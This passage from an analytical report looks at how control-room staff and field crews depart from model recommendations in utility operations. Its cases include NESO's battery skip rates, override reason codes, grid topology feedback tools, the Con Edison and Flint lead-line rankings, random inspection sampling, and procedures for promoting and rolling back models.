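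Control room staff also could not see how much energy a battery had left, so they limited each instruction to 15 minutes and later to 30. The grid's technical rules now require storage owners to declare how much energy each unit can deliver or absorb, and owners have until 5 November 2026 to comply.

NESO's later cost analysis found that in 2025 every technology except large gas plants earned more from instructions given out of price order than it would have earned with no skips. This complicates the owners' case, because batteries as a group may have gained from skips. The owner of a cheap battery could still lose out when it stood idle while a more expensive one ran.

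### What happened to the rates

ESS News reports that the skip rate for batteries fell from an average of 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, and the rate for pumped storage fell from 59% to 49%. The article doesn't name the measure, but these must be technology-specific rates. Relative rates add up to the overall rate, which was only about 40% in early 2025, so no single technology's relative rate could have reached 49%.

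NESO's stage 5 Post System Action rate for all technologies together was 43% in January 2025. In each of the first five months of 2026 it was between 29% and 31%, compared with 38% to 43% a year earlier, according to *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the fall to better control-room tools, including a monitor that shows engineers their skips in near real time. The government's energy department, DESNZ, also reports the improvement in its *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026), but it relies on NESO's dashboard, so this isn't independent confirmation.

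The summer figures were less encouraging. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives a skip rate of 35% for June and 39% for July. The July rate was about two percentage points lower than in July 2025, but only because the total volume of balancing actions grew faster than the skipped volume, which rose from 205 to 241 gigawatt-hours.

Accounts of the battery skip rate differ partly because they cover different periods. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*, the rate fell from 47% in January 2025 to 42% in December. Kirk Wilson and colleagues described it as roughly constant in the first months of 2026. In September, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reported a rise, whereas NESO's year-on-year comparison showed a fall. A rate can be lower than a year ago and still have been rising since spring, so a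 battery owner should ask for the monthly series.

### Looking for causes

NESO commissioned a root-cause analysis because the skip rate doesn't show why engineers passed over cheaper units. The main work, which tested 25 hypotheses, ended in April 2026. The analysts checked whether each suspected cause correlated with the skip rate and could predict skips, and they compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models. They rated an effect as strong if, for example, it changed the skip rate by more than 2% or affected more than 5% of the skipped volume, though some ratings also required judgement.

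The table regroups the main results from NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* by where a remedy would have to start.

| Source | Suspected cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring method | Units providing mandatory frequency response | Strong |
| Measuring method | Units under contract to provide reserve power | Strong |
| Measuring method | Pumped storage held ready to move in one direction only | Moderate |
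| Measuring method | Limits on how fast units can change output | Weak |
| Tools and workload | Division of units into zones | Strong |
| Tools and workload | Advice from the older dispatch software | Moderate |
| Tools and workload | Behaviour of the Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Tools and workload | Broken communication links with units | Moderate |
| Forecasts | Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate |
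| Forecasts | Errors in demand forecasts | Weak |
| Judgement | Keeping spare capacity before the evening peak | Moderate |
| Judgement | Differences between individual operators | Weak |

The measuring method caused some of the largest effects. A unit that provides frequency response must keep some capacity free, and stage 5 counts that capacity as skipped. Stage 6 removes these units, which eliminates 0.6 of the 2.0 terawatt-hours of skips, or 30%. The pumped-storage problem is harder to correct in the published figures because NESO cannot release the data under old contracts.

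NESO lists the effect of zones under operational discretion. The control room sorts units into groups, such as north, south, wind, batteries and pumped storage, to share out the work and to suit the dispatch software. An engineer may pick the cheapest unit in one zone while a cheaper one stands idle in another. Each engineer's choice can be sensible on its own, so training them to follow the price order more carefully would do little, and the remedy is software that optimises across all zones.

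Workload also varies within the hour. In March 2025, skipped volume was up to 15% higher around the hour and half-hour, when prices change and many units alter their output together. Engineers then have to issue many instructions in a short time and may favour units that respond quickly over cheaper ones.

The weak result for individual operators supports only limited conclusions. The analysts found little relationship between skips and an operator's total experience, and a moderate one for operators with fewer shifts in the data, where chance has more influence. A comparison between operators also can't detect habits they all share. It would miss, for example, a shared habit of keeping too much spare capacity before the evening peak.

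The attempt to model all the causes together was inconclusive. NESO found that relationships were often intermittent or contradictory, so nobody can yet divide the skip rate neatly into justified and avoidable parts.

### Recording the reason at the time

The analysts had to infer reasons because the control room had no central record of them. A NESO innovation project described by the Energy Networks Association also planned to use an indirect method, training a model to predict the control room's instructions and then examining which factors most affected the predictions. The project team considered direct methods impractical because there were too many instructions. Such a model could show that engineers avoid batteries when demand changes quickly, but not whether they do so because they lack time or because they distrust the batteries' data.

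A better record would first separate skips, which depart from the price order, from overrides, which depart from the dispatch software's recommendation. An engineer who accepts a poor recommendation can cause a skip without overriding anything.

| | Result follows the feasible price order | Result departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed the recommendation | Routine case | Skip caused by the software, or by a limit missing from the measure |
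| Operator overrode the recommendation | Operator corrected the software | Skip caused by the override, whether sound or mistaken |

A skip rate combines both cases in the right-hand column and leaves out cases where the operator corrected the software. The utility therefore has to record both the recommendation and the action.

It also needs a reason for each override. Free text is slow to write and hard to count, so a short list of reason codes is more practical. The following list is a suggestion and does not come from NESO.

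| Reason code | What a reviewer can check | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|
| Network limit | Line flows and limits at the time | Justified |
| Unit committed to another service | Contracts and earlier instructions | Justified |
| Unit too slow or unreachable | Declared notice time, communication log | Justified |
| Saved for later | Forecasts at the time | Justified if the forecasts supported it |
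| Data looked wrong | Later meter readings | Depends on the evidence the operator had |
| No time to instruct several units | Number of instructions in those minutes | Avoidable with better tools or more staff |
| Mistake | Operator's note | Avoidable with training or a clearer screen |

Classifying an override as "avoidable" shouldn't imply that the operator was at fault. If only respectable reasons are acceptable, a busy engineer will record "network limit", and the utility will never learn that it needs better software. Reviewers should also keep a category for unexplained overrides instead of forcing each one into "avoidable" or "justified". If the same justified reason keeps recurring, the utility can consider adding it to the model as a constraint.

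Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports that NESO's control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026. That is nearly five a minute on average, too many for operators to enter a reason for each. The software can fill in reason codes that it can verify, such as a full line or a reserve contract. It can then prompt the operator to explain the remaining cases above a certain cost, preferably within the same shift, and reviewers can examine a random sample of the cheaper ones. NESO plans to move in this direction, with systems to log key decisions, the actions taken and the rationale.

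### Estimating what the other choice would have cost

Electricity dispatch is unusually easy to check afterwards because each unit that the control room skipped had a stated price. NESO calculated what its balancing actions cost in 2025 and what they would have cost with no skips at stage 6. The difference averaged £2.9 million a month, or 3.5% of the cost of energy balancing. The skip rate was about ten times that percentage, which suggests that many skipped units were only slightly cheaper than the ones used.

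Even this figure is probably too high. The calculation treats each period separately and assumes perfect hindsight. LCP Delta checked the calculation and agreed that these assumptions probably inflate the result. The calculation also allows batteries to run more often than they realistically could. Limiting them to one full cycle a day reduces the estimated cost by about 25%.

An example from NESO's 2025 forum shows why treating periods separately is misleading. A battery has 15 megawatt-hours to sell at £50 each. The control room needs 40 megawatt-hours now and 30 in a later half-hour. In each period it can buy 15 megawatt-hours at £15 each, and the rest must come from the battery or from a more expensive unit, priced at £75 per megawatt-hour now and £200 later.

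| | Cost now | Cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the battery now | £1,725 | £3,225 | £4,950 |
| Save the battery for later | £2,100 | £975 | £3,075 |

Saving the battery costs £375 more in the first period and £2,250 less in the second. The skip-rate method still counts 15 megawatt-hours as skipped in the first period, a rate of 37.5%. NESO once considered separating out such "economic skips" by checking whether the control room used the unit within the next four hours and so avoided more expensive energy. It later left them in the cost estimate to keep the method simple.

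The four-hour test would also have been imperfect, because it relies on what happened later. An engineer might override the system to save a battery for an evening peak that every forecast predicted but that never came. The override would cost money, but it would have been a sound decision on the evidence available. Reviewers should record the quality of the decision separately from its outcome, and to judge that quality they need the forecast as it stood at the time.

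Other utilities can't always estimate what would have happened under a different decision. When a duty manager cancels a recommended dig, the utility learns whether she was right only if someone inspects the pipe or it later bursts, so cancelled digs need the same random checks as abstentions. After a power shutoff, a reviewer can't observe what would have happened with the power on, but can still check whether the officer's stated reason was true.

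### Why fewer overrides is a poor target

In February 2026, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, set a target of 30% for the average stage 5 Post System Action rate from January to June (Dyke, 2026, *Skip Rate Reduction Target*). The actual average was 31%. Dyke declined to set a separate target for each technology, although many in the industry wanted batteries to match fossil-fuel plants. He promised to keep publishing the separate rates.

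A good argument for a public target is that battery owners, who had complained for years about a problem NESO was slow to measure, can use it to hold NESO to account. But most of the improvement came in 2025, before the target existed, so it is stronger evidence for publishing the rate and improving the tools than for setting a target.

Using a simplified analysis with limited data, NESO estimates that a skip rate of at least 21% is unavoidable under its method, so a target of zero would make no sense. It also warns that a lower skip rate doesn't guarantee lower costs, and that staff could concentrate on the largest skips by volume, which are not necessarily the most expensive.

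The greater danger is that operators stop making sound overrides. Suppose they make 100 in a month, of which 70 save £1,000 each and 30 lose £1,000 each, for a net saving of £40,000. A manager tells them to halve the number. If they can't tell in advance which overrides will pay off and drop both kinds in proportion, the net saving falls to £20,000, even though they have met the manager's target. Operators who have to defend every override may also follow recommendations they suspect are wrong, because nobody will ask them to explain doing so.

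The control room could also meet a target by relabelling actions. It applies the tags that exclude actions at stage 3, so it could lower the rate by tagging more of them as network-related. There is no evidence that NESO's staff have done this, but a utility with a similar target should have someone outside the control room check a sample of tags. The utility could also base its target on the estimated cost of avoidable overrides and the share of overrides without an explanation, since operators can reduce both without giving up a sound decision.

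Strictly following the price order can be expensive when a battery is behind a congested line. NESO pays the battery to stop discharging because the line is full. The battery still has its energy, so its operator plans to discharge it in the next period, and NESO has to pay again. The battery may be the cheapest choice each time, but the payments add up until the congestion ends. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate the extra cost at £58.2 million to £97.9 million in 2025. At £2.9 million a month, ordinary energy skips cost about £35 million over the same year.

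Engineers sometimes pass over such a battery to avoid this cycle, and NESO records a skip. They do this inconsistently, so owners find it hard to predict when their batteries will be passed over. NESO's shortlist includes a rule that the control room should turn down generators before storage in these places, and a consultation on the shortlist is due to open on 29 October 2026. If NESO adopts the rule, an engineer who passes over the battery will be following the official order, so NESO will have to stop counting the decision as a skip.

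## Bringing field knowledge into the ranking

NESO's proposed rule about batteries behind congested lines would turn engineers' experience into official practice. Most field knowledge stays in a technician's memory or on a work sheet, so the software makes the same poor recommendation the next month.

### Four kinds of field knowledge

Suppose a water utility's software ranks pipes for replacement. The crews know that a colleague renewed a joint on Station Road in May and never filed the form. They know that a locked yard stops the digger from reaching one pipe, that a certain make of valve sticks in frost, and that the map shows a main on the wrong side of the road. They also know which house has a patient on home dialysis, who can't go a morning without water.

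The utility needs a different route for each kind of knowledge.

| Kind | Example | Route into the system | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to correct | The joint on Station Road is new | Correct the asset record, attach the evidence and recalculate the score | When the pipe changes again |
| Standing constraint | Crews can't dig outside the school in term time | Add a rule with a named owner | At a fixed review date |
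| One-off exception | A street market blocks the road on Saturday | Override this one recommendation and give the reason | Automatically, after the event |
| Hunch to test | Joints fitted by one contractor seem to fail early | Check records or inspect a few joints, then add an input to the model if the pattern holds | When the test ends |

Sending field knowledge down the wrong route causes errors later. If a manager only moves the Station Road pipe down the list, the wrong age stays in the database and the next run moves the pipe back up. A manager who once traced the noise on Mill Lane to the workshop might set the software to ignore noise there permanently, and it would then miss a real leak next year. The reason code for an override can help sort these cases, but someone has to follow it up.

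Hunches need the most care because experienced people are often right but can be just as sure when they are wrong. Suppose a technician suspects that one contractor's joints are worse than the rest. Over five years, 12 of the contractor's 400 joints failed (3%), against 90 of 6,000 others (1.5%). If his joints were no worse, the chance of 12 or more failures would be only about 2%. But the technician may have formed the hunch from those same failures, in which case this calculation overstates the evidence for it. Soil could also explain the difference if the contractor's joints all lie in clay that shifts in dry summers. A fairer test would compare joints in the same soil and count only future failures.

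The dialysis patient increases the harm a pipe failure would cause but doesn't change its probability, so this fact belongs in the estimated harm of missing a failure. An engineer who raises the pipe's score by hand may get the pipe replaced sooner, but the score is then no longer a probability.

### Asking operators why they would refuse

Operators can't easily list everything they know, but they can usually point out what is wrong with a particular plan. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed switching layouts, similar to those from GridOptions, to operators at European transmission companies and asked them, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The researchers, who work at the grid companies Elia Group and TenneT and at a German research centre, turned the answers into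 constraints for the optimisation software.

Some of the constraints are physical. For example, a layout must relieve an overload without creating another, keep voltages within safe limits and survive any single failure. Other constraints are practical, such as keeping the number of switching actions low and coordinating with neighbouring grids.

An operator's reason for refusing a layout may rule out thousands of others with the same fault before anyone has to look at them, while the refusal alone rules out only that layout. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) notes that companies may benefit from changing the layout every hour or even every 15 minutes, and that it isn't practical for operators to compare thousands of candidates in that time.

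Not every reason an operator gives for refusing a layout should become a permanent rule. A voltage limit is a permanent constraint, but a constraint added because a crew is working in the substation this week should expire when the work ends. A layout refused because it looks unfamiliar needs testing. If a designer bans unfamiliar layouts, operators will never see them often enough to get used to them. It would be sensible to run the optimisation with and without each proposed rule, so that operators can see how much congestion or cost the rule adds.

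Some constraints are hard to write down even when everyone agrees on them. For *InnOpTEM*, Lichtinghagen, Stein and colleagues (2026) held workshops with planners and control-room operators from all four German transmission companies. The researchers prioritised the most relevant constraints because some were too complex to include and others lacked data. Tests on past data suggested that their methods could reduce redispatch (changing power stations' output to relieve congested lines). But operators would still have to check the results extensively, particularly for short-circuit currents and for power shifting onto lower-voltage grids.

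The grid data may also be wrong. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports a first evaluation on 71 past operating days in Germany. All the solutions looked workable on an initial assessment, but the researchers still recommend keeping a person involved after the optimisation. Components in the data didn't always match real ones, and some connections didn't correspond to a real switch. When an operator notices such a connection, it should be corrected in the grid data so that every later calculation uses the correction.

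### Recalculating after the operator's changes

*Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff et al., 2026) lists 14 constraints on switching layouts, only four of which can go directly into standard optimisation. The other ten include equipment wear, staff availability and the need to keep the grid easy to restore after a blackout. The researchers therefore built a prototype that lets an operator correct a plan and then recalculates the rest.

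The software first proposes a layout for each hour. The operator can confirm a switching action, edit it, forbid it or add another. For each hour, she decides whether the software must keep the layout, choose from a shortlist or search freely. The software reuses most of its earlier calculations, so several rounds of review are practical.

Gardner and colleagues tried this on 12 hours of a test grid modelled on the German grid as expected in 2037. The objective was mainly the cost of relieving congestion, plus a penalty for wasting renewable power. The first optimisation improved it by 47.3% compared with no switching, but the plan needed 76 changes to substations and lines, largely because it kept alternating between two layouts from the sixth hour onwards.

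The researchers tested using each of these layouts throughout the last seven hours. Neither made the objective more than 0.5% worse, so alternating between them had gained almost nothing. They kept the better one, used it for the fifth hour too, and simplified the first three hours by changing the settings of one substation. The final plan needed only 10 changes and was 0.2% worse than the first plan.

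This was one demonstration on a test grid, so it doesn't show how well operators would do with the tool during a shift. A penalty on switching might also have stopped the alternation without human help, and Groeneveld and colleagues already count switching actions as an objective. The final plan is a better argument for feedback, because it included a layout that wasn't among the options prepared in advance and that the software therefore couldn't have chosen. The prototype doesn't yet show short-circuit currents or the flows after the worst single failure, so an operator would have to check both elsewhere.

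Recalculation is useful even when the operator's change seems minor. According to *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), companies often leave optimal layouts unused or apply only parts of them, based on operators' experience. An operator who applies half of a plan may end up with a layout that the software never checked. If she enters the change and reruns the calculation, she finds out whether that half is safe by itself.

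### Con Edison's engineers question a model

Consolidated Edison began working with Columbia University in 2004 to predict failures in New York's underground electricity network. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, describes the resulting rankings of feeders, the large cables that carry power from substations into neighbourhoods, and of manholes, where damaged insulation occasionally causes fires or explosions. Several of the researchers worked for Con Edison.

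The feeder ranking uses about 300 features, such as past failures and the share of old paper-insulated cable. A feeder has about 150 sections on average, and replacing a section costs about $18,000. Age alone is a poor guide to which sections to replace first, because some old ones have run for a very long time without trouble.

The researchers chose features that engineers would recognise, so that the engineers could troubleshoot the model and suggest additions. For example, an engineer might see that a feeder ranks high because of six past failures and remember that the failures stopped after a crew replaced one bad joint. She can then check whether the database includes the new joint. If she saw only a score, she could disagree with it but couldn't say what to fix.

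The manhole data were much rougher. Some of the project's records dated back to the 1880s, according to *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, and dispatchers had described manhole events in shorthand. In *Reducing noise in labels and features for a real world dataset*, Passonneau, Rudin and colleagues (2009) found that parts of the model lacked working definitions, and they developed a way for Con Edison's experts to help label the data.

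*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool that profiles individual manholes. Experts' feedback on the profiles helped the researchers remove outliers and falsely predictive features. In an invented example, crews might file several visit reports after each fire, so the number of recorded visits to a manhole would appear to predict fires very well in a test on past data. An engineer who knows when crews write the reports would see that this feature is useless for prediction.

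The rankings also left out the cost of repairs and travel. *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) notes that crews who followed the list strictly might have to cross the city and back for each manhole. Travel time is always a constraint, and a separate calculation can plan the route without changing the estimates of which manholes are dangerous.

### How the Flint model ranked homes

Engineers' objections helped improve the model in New York, but in Flint, Michigan, the city and its contractor set the model's ranking aside, which makes Flint a harsher test of human discretion. In 2014, Flint began taking its drinking water from a river without treating it properly. The water corroded the service lines, which connect each home to the main, and lead entered the supply. The city had to replace lines made of lead or galvanised steel, but it didn't know where they were.

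*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimated the probability of a hazardous line at each home from the home's age, value and location, and from old city records. A second statistical layer adjusted for differences between neighbourhoods and moved the estimates for areas with few digs towards the city average. The homes most likely to have hazardous lines came first on the replacement list, and the result of each dig went back into the model.

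Of 1,489 homes that the city's records listed as copper and whose lines were later verified, at least 365 (25%) had lead or galvanised steel in some part of the line. The verified homes weren't a random sample, so the error rate for the whole city may differ. The researchers kept the records as an input and let the model learn how much weight to give them.

Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that workers inspected 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over and discarded the predictions. By mid-December, crews had checked 10,531 properties and found 1,567 hazardous lines, or 15%. In *Getting the Lead Out* (2020), Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz also calculated 15% for 2018 from public excavation data.

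Some accounts give a figure above 80% for the earlier period. Abernethy and colleagues report 81.2%, but they count only visits where crews intended to replace a line. The 70% figure probably includes exploratory checks at homes where nobody expected lead. They also report 98%, which the proposed method achieved in a simulation.

Even the 70% reflects people's decisions as well as the model. Abernethy and colleagues had wide discretion over which homes to inspect, but they write that, for political and logistical reasons, they had less influence on which lines the city replaced. The programme's manager also considered which homes had young children or older people, and worked in the areas with the most lead.

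### Why the city departed from the ranking

The handover went badly. AECOM's project manager told the reporter that he had received only a heat map. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, said his team had offered a score for every address and that five of his emails had gone unanswered.

The mayor wanted work in every ward, so that no council member would have to ask why a district had been left out. In mid-2018, crews found lead in lines that had seemed to be copper. They had been using hydrovacs, trucks that dig a small hole with a water jet and a vacuum, and the hole sometimes exposed only the copper part of the line. The mayor switched to full excavation and eventually wanted to check every active line, partly because residents wouldn't trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe.

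The discovery about small holes was valuable field knowledge because it showed that some recorded results were wrong. It justified digging larger holes, but not starting in neighbourhoods where hardly anyone had lead. The wish to reassure every household is also a reasonable argument for checking every home, but it doesn't help decide which to check first. Schwartz supported checking every line, as Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019) reports, and argued that the ranking would still help the city decide where to go next month.

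The ward figures give a rough idea of how many fewer hazardous lines crews found because of the rule. From January to August 2018, crews investigated 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46 (4%). In the Fifth Ward, they investigated 163 homes and found lead at 156 (96%). If the city had moved 500 of the Second Ward digs to the Fifth, where the model predicted lead at 80% of homes, it would have found about 400 more hazardous lines there and about 19 fewer in the Second Ward. The Second Ward would still have had 720 digs, so its residents would still have seen many crews at work.

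Part of the fall in 2018 had other causes. The 2017 team had worked where lead was most concentrated, and the city had fewer hazardous lines than early estimates suggested. But plenty of lead remained in places that crews rarely visited. Webb and colleagues found that the precinct with the highest predicted rate, 93%, had no excavations in 2018. The precinct with the most excavations, 417, had a predicted rate of 14%, and crews found almost no lead there.

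The lower hit rate was also expensive. Webb and colleagues put the cost at $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for an excavation that finds a safe line. At a hit rate of r, each replaced line therefore costs

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

dollars. This is about $6,300 at 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The second figure is probably too high for 2018, because some of that year's checks used the cheaper hydrovac.

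### What followed

In February 2019 the city agreed to return to the model as part of a lawsuit by residents and groups including the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city had to excavate up to 5,200 of the highest-ranked addresses before any others, with limited exceptions, and report its progress monthly. The hit rate rose from 15% to 70%, according to *MLive*, a summary of local reporting written by the researchers' own company, BlueConduit. The source isn't independent, but such a large recovery would be hard to explain if crews had simply been running out of lead to find.

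The ranking didn't solve the programme's other problems. The city kept missing deadlines, and a federal court found it in contempt in March 2024, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. The state then took over the remaining work required by the settlement.

Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to *ICYMI* (2026), a statement from EGLE, Michigan's environment department. The statement puts the cost at roughly $140 million. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews excavated roughly 31,930 addresses, where they replaced 11,600 lines, cut and capped 1,380, and found 18,950 made of copper. Also on 31 July, crews disconnected the last property whose owner had refused an inspection.

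The city thus checked nearly every active line, as the mayor had wanted. Under that policy, a ranking could not have avoided most of the digs at copper homes. It could only have shortened the wait for families with lead lines, many of whom lived in precincts where crews did little work in 2018.

The Flint case supports calculating the cost of a rule that departs from a model's ranking before adopting it. It doesn't show that a model locates lead more accurately than experienced crews, because nobody compared the crews' judgements with the ranking. Officials and managers chose to depart from the ranking, mostly for reasons unrelated to where the lead was.

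### How a ranking can confirm itself

A ranking also determines which assets the utility learns about. Suppose a utility has 500 valves in an old town and 500 on a newer estate. Its model ranks the old town higher, so crews carry out all 100 of the year's inspections there, and the utility doesn't learn that 100 of the estate's valves (20%) are faulty.

| | Old town | Newer estate |
|---|---|---|
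| Valves | 500 | 500 |
| Inspected | 100 | 0 |
| Faults found | 30 | 0 |
| Recorded fault rate, counting uninspected valves as sound | 6% | 0% |

The next model, trained on these records, predicts that valves on the estate never fail, so crews go to the old town again. The model will also do well in tests on past data, because the only recorded faults are where the old ranking sent crews. Ten more years of such data would increase the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

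The utility could leave uninspected valves out of the training data, but the model might then rate valves on the estate as being as bad as the ones crews chose to inspect. Something like this may have happened in Flint. The first large batch of digs was at homes chosen because lead seemed likely, and 165 of 171 excavations (96%) found lead in the public part of the line. A report based on early digs and city records estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing, but the final count was about 13,000, including those that crews cut and capped. Empty houses probably explain some of the difference, since about a third of the city's homes were unoccupied. Abernethy and colleagues described the first homes as "cherry-picked" and pressed for inspections across the city.

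The problem is less serious for obvious failures, such as a burst main or a burning manhole, because someone will report them wherever they happen. It is worst for hidden faults, such as lead pipes and stuck valves, which are found only if someone looks for them.

### What a random sample costs

The utility can break this loop by reserving a few inspections for randomly chosen assets that the ranking would leave out. Suppose 20 of the 100 inspections go to randomly chosen valves on the estate and find 4 faults on average. The same 20 inspections in the old town would have found about 6, so the utility finds about two fewer faults that year. If only 2% of the estate's valves were faulty, the sample would usually find none, and the utility would find nearly six fewer faults on average. The difference is probably smaller in both cases, because the utility would drop the 20 lowest-ranked inspections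 in the old town, which are less likely to find faults than the others there.

Twenty inspections are enough to expose the false belief that valves on the estate never fail. If 20% of the valves are faulty, a sample of 20 has only about a 1% chance of finding no faults, compared with 11% for a sample of ten. The estimated fault rate would still be imprecise, since 4 faults in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%. To narrow that range, the utility has to repeat the sample for several years and combine the results.

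It should also record each valve's chance of selection. Every valve on the estate had a 1 in 25 chance, so each fault found there represents about 25, and 4 faults suggest about 100 in total. Without these weights, the next model would treat the 4 faults on the estate as minor compared with the many found in the old town.

Cheap inspections can save money. In Flint, a hydrovac inspection cost as little as $250, while an unnecessary excavation cost $2,500, so inspecting first saves money when the chance of a safe line is above 10%. For 1,000 homes, 77% of which have hazardous lines, Abernethy and colleagues calculate that each replaced line costs $5,325 if crews inspect every home first and $5,747 if they inspect none. The actual saving would be smaller, because 20 to 25% of hydrovac digs failed, mainly where there was pavement, and the small holes later proved misleading.

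The researchers' preferred method concentrated inspections on homes where the result would be most informative for the model, typically those with a probability near 70%. In their simulations, this saved more than inspecting either random homes or the riskiest ones. But the method depends on reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty. If the model's predictions for the estate were confident but wrong, the method would seldom select homes there, so part of the sample should be completely random.

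Con Edison had a more thorough and more expensive solution. *Reactive point processes* (2015) describes a policy of inspecting every manhole once every five years, with unscheduled inspections when workers are there for another job. For the 53,000 manholes in the study, that means about 10,600 scheduled inspections a year. This policy also produces data on low-ranked manholes, and crews can repair any faults they find.

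A random sample is useful only if it stays random. A crew that finds a locked gate should record the failed visit and return with a key rather than inspect the valve next door, because valves behind locked gates may get less maintenance and fail more often. A manager short of staff will want to cut the random inspections first, because they find the fewest faults per visit. The utility should therefore fix the number of random inspections at the start of the year and require the model's owner to approve any cut.

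## Putting a model into service and withdrawing it

Random inspections give the next model better data, but they don't show whether it should replace the one crews already use. Promotion is the decision to let a new model version or threshold influence live operations, and rollback is returning to an earlier version, threshold or manual procedure. A utility should plan both together, because people who have just argued for a new model are poorly placed to decide later that it has failed.

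### From a registered version to daily use

Suppose the water utility has trained a new leak model. A careful release could go through these steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides whether to go on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered version | The developers store the code, training data, settings and threshold under one version number | Lead developer | A colleague can rebuild the model and get the same scores |
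| Test on past events | The model scores failures that it never saw in training | Analyst outside the development team | Failures caught, false alarms, calibration |
| Shadow run | The model scores live data, and nobody acts on the output | Control-room manager | Late or missing inputs, crashes, recommendations per day |
| Comparison on the same events | The analyst compares the old and new models failure by failure | Analyst and a field engineer | Every disagreement, with the field result |
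| Limited use | Crews in one district work from the new model | That district's duty manager | Dry trenches, overrides, workload |
| Sign-off | A named operational owner accepts or refuses the version | Head of network operations | The whole file, including failed tests |
| Monitoring | The utility watches the version for as long as it is in service | The same owner | Precision, calibration, changes in the incoming data |

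A test on past events has to use the data as they stood at the time. Reports that crews file after a manhole fire and pipe records that clerks correct after a burst contain information the model wouldn't have in service, so using them will make the test result too good.

The shadow run, during which crews still follow the old model, exposes problems that cleaned historical data hide, such as meter readings that arrive three hours late. Sixty nights without a crash are only modest evidence of reliability, since they are still consistent with a 5% chance of a crash each night. The shadow run also cannot show whether the new model's extra recommendations are right, because crews do not dig at those places. The utility should therefore inspect a random sample of the places where the two models disagree.

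Approval should also cover what the version may do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that help run computer networks and IT services. It proposes a contract that ties each level of authority to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, staged rollout and rollback duties. The surveyed evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change a network's configuration. By the same logic, approval for a leak model to recommend digs does not allow it to close valves.

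The operational owner should answer for both excavations that find no leak and leaks that are missed, as with the choice of a threshold. Developers who have spent a year on a model shouldn't approve it. Little direct evidence shows that these practices improve outcomes. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies from several industries and found many proposals for release gates, audit logs and bundles of evidence, but fewer tests of them in realistic production settings.

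Some industries let software decide when to put a model into service. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in car-parts factories that retrains each product's models about three times a quarter. The best of several candidates replaces the current model only if it performs better and meets fixed minimum standards. About 78% of retrained models pass. These figures come from the company's own dashboards, but the method is plausible for a factory, where sensors continuously measure the results of each setting. A utility would have less evidence for comparing models, since it may wait years for 50 failures.

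The factories' monitoring is easier to copy. Once a week, the software checks whether incoming sensor readings still resemble the training data. Changes in equipment or process prompted 68% of the retraining cycles, and declining performance prompted the other 32%, so a utility should probably recheck a model when its maintenance log records such a change.

### Thresholds, data feeds and screens

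A new threshold can change as many decisions as a new model, so the utility should store each threshold as a versioned setting with its value, owner, date and reason. It should also replay recent cases with the new threshold before anyone acts on it. If the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the replay lists the extra streets that crews would have dug up last month. When a new model needs a new threshold, the two should share a version number, so that nobody restores the old model with the new threshold by accident.

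A change in a data feed can alter a model's output even if the model's code stays the same. Suppose a contractor replaces a district meter, and the new one reports cubic metres per hour instead of litres per second. A normal night flow of 6 litres per second then arrives as 21.6, which looks like a burst main.

Data can change in meaning while keeping the same format. When PG&E introduced more sensitive protection settings, which cut power faster after a fault, its outage records no longer reflected the same behaviour. PG&E adjusted the training data for its wildfire model to allow for this.

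Screens need to be tested separately, with operators and recorded cases, because a display change such as a wider forecast band can affect operators' decisions even when the forecast is the same.

A change can skip the three-month shadow run and go straight to sign-off if a replay of last year's cases produces the same recommendations and the operator's screen looks no different. Where possible, the utility should release one change at a time. If a new model and a new meter feed start on the same day and false alarms double that week, staff won't be able to tell which one to withdraw.

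### Six failures gained, two lost

Suppose the analyst now compares the two leak models on the same 50 failures.

| | New model caught it | New model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model caught it | 39 | 2 | 41 |
| Old model missed it | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The new model caught 90% of the failures and the old one 82%. The 42 failures on which the models agree don't help to tell them apart, so the exact McNemar test uses only the eight disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2, in either direction, is

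2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 256 = 74 / 256 ≈ 0.29

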